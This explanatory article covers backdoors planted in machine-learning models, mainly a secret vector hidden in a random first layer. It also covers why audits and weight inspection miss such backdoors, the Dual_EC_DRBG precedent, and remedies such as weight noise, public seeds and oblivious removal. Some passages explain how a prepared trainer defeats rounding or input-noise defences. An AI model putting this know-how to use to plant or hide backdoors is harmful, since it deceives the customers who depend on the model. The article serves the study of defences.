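Some vision transformers come closer. They cut a picture into patches and multiply each patch by a matrix. MoCo v3, a training method that Facebook's AI researchers published in 2021, freezes this matrix at its random starting values to make training more stable. In the small version, the matrix reduces the 768 numbers of a patch to 384. With only two inputs per output, a backdoor in this layer would have a strength of at most about 0.25, so anyone could do better than the trainer by changing a single pixel. The later layers also aren't bi-Lipschitz, and the frozen weights come from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one. Bogdanov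 and colleagues suspect that their results extend to other kinds of random matrix but leave the question open.

Random projections fit the conditions best. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, includes a tool that draws a Gaussian matrix and uses it to shrink data. If a supplier sends a customer such a matrix for comparing pictures or sensor readings stored as whole numbers, all three conditions hold, because there are no later layers to check. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their method puts a backdoor in the random projection itself, whatever follows it. A customer who runs the tool on their own computer draws a fresh matrix, so nobody has a secret unless someone has tampered with the software.

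The type of data also matters. Random projections are often used on word counts, which are whole numbers but mostly zeros. Adding z would turn about half of those zeros into −1, and a program could easily reject a document with negative counts.

Many similarity-search systems also apply a random matrix but then discard most of the result. SimHash, for example, stores only whether each product is positive or negative. Doubling every number in an input leaves these signs unchanged, so anyone can make a perfect collision. RaBitQ, a 2024 method available in the vector database Milvus, first applies a random rotation, which preserves the length of every vector and so shrinks no direction. It then keeps only about one bit per coordinate, which again gives many inputs the same code. Random Fourier features fail in a similar way because the cosine function repeats its values.

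Someone other than the company that sells the model may hold the secret. An employee who controls the random seed could plant z without telling anyone, and so could someone who altered the random number generator. An honest company may therefore need the same protection as its customers.

### What testing and auditing can establish

Suppose a customer hires experts to look for collisions in a first layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, and they find none. If the hardness assumption holds at this size, the experts would almost certainly have failed whether or not the trainer had planted a vector, so the customer learns almost nothing from their failure about whether the trainer did.

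Inspecting the weights adds little. For this layer, no test can have an advantage above about 4%. Suppose the customer initially sees a 10% chance that the trainer planted a vector, and the best possible test flags 52% of models with a planted vector and 48% of those without one. A flag raises the customer's estimate to 10.7%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 9.3%. Examining many models from the same trainer can reveal more, but most customers have only one.

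Proofs about general properties of the weights don't solve this problem either. *ServeGuard* (2026) discusses zero-knowledge proofs that a model's weights stay within limits on size or sparsity, and notes that a suitably hidden payload would satisfy all such limits. It proposes defending the model relative to a publicly declared monitor instead of trying to detect hidden payloads.

A customer might try to audit the training by rerunning it from the recorded starting weights, data and code, and checking that the result matches the delivered model. A trainer who planted z would still pass, because the starting weights come from the trainer's own records and include the planted matrix.

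This is why it helps to ask how a backdoor got into a model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) separates backdoors that enter through poisoned training data from those that enter through direct changes to the model or through tampered randomness. An audit of the data addresses only the first kind. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements a backdoor that enters through tampered randomness, using the striped random weights from the previous section. The label flip comes from the structure of the learned classifier, so an auditor who searched the program for code that checks for a trigger would find nothing.

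Training involves other random choices besides the initial weights. Choi and Wu note that changing the order of the training data alone may make a model perform much worse. So an auditor has to know where all the random numbers came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues listed three ways to deal with this in their 2022 paper. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can sample them and prove the sampling was correct, or several servers can generate them together so that the result is random if at least one server is honest. The customer also needs a proof that the trainer used the numbers as agreed, which takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues also pointed out a more basic limitation, that these methods suit a customer who knows exactly which training program to run and only needs someone else's computers, because a customer who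 also relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed program to check against.

### A first layer from a public seed

The first-layer matrix is easier to protect than the rest of the training. The trainer and customer can agree to compute it by applying a *hash function* to a public *seed*, a short string of text. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random, and nobody knows how to find a text that gives a chosen result.

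For example, the trainer could hash the seed with "row 1, column 1" to get the first entry, with "row 1, column 2" to get the second, and so on. A standard formula converts these numbers into Gaussian ones. The customer repeats the calculation and checks that every entry matches. Computing the about 200,000 entries for the Fashion-MNIST layer takes seconds.

Because the seed determines the matrix, the trainer can no longer choose z first, and they face the same search as an outsider.

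A dishonest trainer could try many seeds and keep the one that suits them best, but this helps very little. For a layer with 784 inputs and 256 outputs, a rough calculation suggests that a trainer who picks z in advance and tries a billion billion seeds could find a matrix in which every product with z is below about 40. Planting z could bring every product below 3.4. The trainer could also run an outsider's search on each matrix, but if each search has a negligible chance of success, so does any efficient number of searches. The parties can prevent the trainer from choosing among seeds by using one that neither controls, such as the numbers from a future lottery draw.

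The public seed protects only the first layer. A trainer could still put a signature circuit in the later layers or poison the training data. The seed must also be fixed before training begins, because the later layers learn to work with one particular matrix. An honest company that used a public seed also couldn't use z to prove ownership.

### The precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG

Cryptographers have already dealt with a standard whose constants may have hidden a secret. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, relied on two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point on such a curve by a whole number, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the number from the original point and the result.

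At each step, the generator has a secret number r. It outputs most of the digits of rQ and uses rP to produce its next secret number. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants P and Q might know a number d for which P = dQ. That person could reconstruct rQ by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits, then multiply it by d to get d(rQ) = rP. From rP they could compute the generator's next secret number and all its later output.

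Shumow and Ferguson couldn't tell whether anyone knew d, because P and Q would look the same either way, just as a planted matrix looks almost the same as an honestly generated one. Users could have removed the doubt by generating their own constants from a random seed, as an appendix to the standard described, but many products used the published ones.

In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had worked to weaken the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Nobody has published d, so there is no public proof that the agency knew it.

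A second incident showed that the secret can belong to someone other than the original designer. In 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Researchers who examined the software discovered that somebody had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another point. If the intruders knew the matching d, they could have decrypted customers' private traffic. An intruder who replaced a company's random first layer before training could gain a similar advantage without the company knowing.

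### Treating a model after delivery

A customer who already has a model can try to spoil z without knowing what z is. Bogdanov and colleagues don't analyse ways of doing this, so the figures below are rough calculations from their formulas. They are for a first layer with 9,000 inputs, 300 outputs and the usual κ. In this layer, changing the single most influential pixel by one grey level moves the output by about 15.

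| Remedy | First-layer distance between x and x + z |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 |
| The same random noise added to both inputs | 0.000001 |
| Random noise of size 0.001 on every weight | 1.6 |
| Random noise of size 0.01 on every weight | 16 |
| Rounding the weights to steps of 0.031 | 15 |
| The same rounding, if the trainer planted z on that grid | At most 0.5 |
| Five extra random rows | About 200 |

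Input noise is a common defence against ordinary adversarial examples, but it doesn't work here. If the customer adds the same noise r to both inputs, then

A(x + z + r) − A(x + r) = Az,

so the noise cancels and the distance stays the same. Drawing separate noise for each input would push the outputs apart, but it would do the same to two copies of one picture. The customer would have to accept larger distances as a match, and x and x + z would still pass.

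Rounding the input also fails against a prepared trainer. Suppose the customer rounds every pixel to a multiple of 8. The trainer can add 8z instead of z, which moves every pixel by exactly one step. The rounded pictures then also differ by 8z, so their outputs are extremely close. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their own defence for classifiers, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an input. The defence requires a limit on the size of the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

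Adding noise to the weights is much more effective. If the customer adds independent random noise of size s to every weight, each product with z changes by about s√n. For 9,000 inputs and s = 0.01, that is about 0.95 per output. Over 300 outputs, the total distance is about 16, so the trainer's collision is no better than changing one pixel. The noise changes the first-layer output of an ordinary picture by only about 1%, and the later layers can't magnify this change much if they are bi-Lipschitz.

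In general, the trainer loses their advantage over a one-pixel change when s reaches about 1/√n. So little noise is enough because the trainer moved each weight by roughly the same amount when planting z. The customer should keep the noisy weights private, because the trainer might otherwise use z as the starting point for a new search. Nobody has published an analysis of how much this secrecy would help.

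Rounding the weights works similarly. With a step of size s, rounding changes each product with z by about s√(n/12). Storing weights between −4 and 4 in 8 bits, a common way to save memory, gives a step of 0.031. In the layer with 9,000 inputs, this changes each product by about 0.85, enough to remove the trainer's lead. In the Fashion-MNIST layer, which has 784 inputs, it changes each product by 0.25, which makes little difference because the planted products are as large as 3.4.

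However, a trainer who expects the rounding can prepare for it. The trainer rounds the weights first, then moves about 22 of the 9,000 weights in a typical row by one step each, until the row's product with z is either zero or one step from zero. If the customer then rounds to the same grid, nothing changes. The customer would have to choose a different step size after receiving the model, or add noise instead.

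The last remedy in the table leaves the model unchanged. The customer draws five random rows, multiplies each by the input, and stores the results next to the embedding. The trainer chose z without knowing these rows, so each product with z is typically around 95, and the chance that all five are below 1 is about one in 24 billion. The system can therefore easily tell x from x + z by comparing their stored numbers.

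The customer should also keep these rows private. A trainer who planted 20 vectors could add, subtract or leave out each one, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations. If the trainer saw a single extra row, they could almost certainly find a combination that this row also shrinks to nearly zero. Finding one that five rows all shrink this much would be much harder. Extra rows help only when the system compares embeddings. If the later layers make a decision from the original 300 outputs, they will still treat x and x + z almost identically.

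Some customers can avoid the issue by not using a neural network. The company that checked for changes in its stock table could hash the table instead, and any altered count would give a completely different hash.

Further training is a less dependable defence. It weakens the trainer's collisions only if it changes the first layer, and then the effect depends on how far the weights move. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoor can survive further training, but left open whether their backdoors in random features can. Choudhary and colleagues tested further training on clean data against the sparse secrets they had planted in image classifiers. This training weakened the backdoor only in some cases, and they judge it unreliable as the only defence.

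A customer who knows where the signature must go can easily block a signature backdoor. Choi and Wu suggest replacing the last part of every input with zeros or random numbers before running the model, which destroys any signature there. But the customer loses any useful information in that part, and a trainer could design the circuit to read the signature from somewhere else.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

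Each of these remedies targets a known type of backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues asked in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) whether a customer could remove any backdoor from a model without looking for it. They compared this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method develops an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gets 15% of questions wrong. To find 27 + 45 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 61, and asks for 27 + 61, which is 88, and 45 − 61, which is 84 after adding 100. The user then asks for 88 + 84, which gives 72, the right answer. Each question is random, so each has only a 15% chance of getting a wrong answer, and the chance that any of the three answers is wrong is less than half. The user can therefore repeat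 the process with new random numbers and take the most common result. Someone who had corrupted the program's answer to 27 + 45 in particular would gain nothing.

To apply this to models, the paper first defines successful removal. The defender chooses a set of "clean" models they would be happy to use, such as those an honest training program would produce. Removal succeeds if it turns the suspicious model into one that is practically indistinguishable from a random member of this set. The attacker's choices then have almost no influence on the result, whatever kind of backdoor they used.

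The procedure requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the customer can check with a sample of labelled data. It also requires the correct labels to follow a simple enough pattern, which the customer generally has to assume. The attacker may control everything about the model but not the true relationship between inputs and labels.

The paper covers three kinds of pattern. The first kind applies to inputs made of +1s and −1s, when every such input is equally likely. Any function of these inputs is a weighted sum of products of entries. For example, the majority vote of three entries is

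½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require that every term in the true function have a weight that is either zero or reasonably large. Small decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs meet this requirement. An attacker can't hide a term with a large weight without making the model noticeably less accurate. An existing algorithm finds these terms by querying the model, without checking every possible term. The defender then estimates their weights from fresh data and uses them to build a new model.

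The second kind of pattern is a linear function, such as a price that rises by a fixed amount per square metre. The defender corrects one prediction at a time. If the attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at some point, the defender queries the model at two other points on a straight line through it and extrapolates from the two answers. Each of these points, taken alone, is a typical input, so an accurate model is probably right on it. The defender repeats this with different lines and takes the median, which removes the effect of occasional bad answers. The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

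But extending the line magnifies small errors. Suppose the two points lie 10 and 11 units from the target, and their correct values are 31 and 34. The line rises by 3 per unit, so the target's value is 1. If the model returns 34.1 instead of 34, the slope becomes 3.1 and the estimate falls to 0, so an error of 0.1 in the model's output becomes an error of 1 in the estimate. In many dimensions, typical points are far from the target, and the guaranteed error bound is 20n times the model's usual error, where n is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, guaranteeing a prediction accurate to within 1 requires a model that is usually accurate to within about 1/16,000.

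The third kind of pattern is a polynomial of low degree, for which the loss grows much faster. The loss is roughly (nd²)ᵈ for n inputs and degree d, so even a quadratic function of 784 inputs would multiply errors by about ten million, ignoring constant factors.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also explain why their method succeeds where averaging over noisy copies of an input fails. A malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers on every input close to a target, so all the noisy copies give the same wrong answer. This affects so few inputs that the model's average accuracy hardly changes. Their method instead queries typical inputs from the whole range, and the trainer can't corrupt many of those without being noticed.

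The procedure wouldn't remove the planted first-layer vector. A layer that computes Ax is a linear function, so extending lines through its outputs returns Ax exactly, and x and x + z still collide. Removal works on backdoors that make a model deviate from the correct answers, but an embedding usually has no correct answer, and the planted vector is a property of the function.

### When a defence is possible at all

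*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task, in which a defender receives a model and one input and has to decide whether that input triggers a backdoor in the model. The defender doesn't have to judge whether the model contains a backdoor.

The paper sets this up as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a classifier from an agreed class and a source of inputs.
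2. The source produces a random input, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the classifier with another from the same class. The new one must give a different label on the trigger but may disagree with the original on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original classifier with an ordinary random input, or the altered classifier with the trigger, and has to say which.

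The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two classifiers that differ only on that input and call either one the original, and no defender could know which one the attacker had called the original.

A defender with unlimited time succeeds almost always if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's *VC dimension*. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of inputs to which classifiers in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender uses the suspicious classifier to label batches of random inputs, each small enough that it probably contains no input whose label the attacker changed. The defender then predicts the label of the input in question from each batch and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the classifier's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

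This procedure can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also show that defence can be much faster than learning. For decision trees with random inputs, the defender only has to count the yes-or-no questions on the input's path through the tree. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endings and the input reaches one after 40 questions. A random input has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting that far in this tree. But a change to the tree that affects very few inputs usually needs a path about this long, so the defender should reject the input.

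The paper's negative result is that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all reasonably sized circuits of yes-or-no operations. The attacker can scramble a circuit so that no efficient defence can detect whether it treats one input as a special case. Large neural networks can compute the same functions as these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network. A defence might still work for networks produced by ordinary training.

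The two 2024 papers make almost opposite assumptions about the attacker. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the source of inputs but not the trigger, while Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the source or the correct labels. For a tax office that uses a model to screen returns, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic, because a dishonest trainer would want to protect particular clients. But in Christiano and colleagues' paper, the defender can read the whole model, and the correct labels don't have to follow a simple pattern.

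Neither defence applies to the planted first layer. In the defendability game, the altered classifier gives a wrong label on one trigger, whereas z works on every input and doesn't change any label. The proofs also don't cover the deep networks most people use. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

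Papers from 2026 have done more to show the need for removal methods than to provide them. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their experiments that researchers should develop defences that don't rely on detection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* calls removal without detection the natural response when a defender can't obtain representative examples of the trigger. A dishonest trainer's customer usually can't obtain them, because the trainer has no reason to share any.
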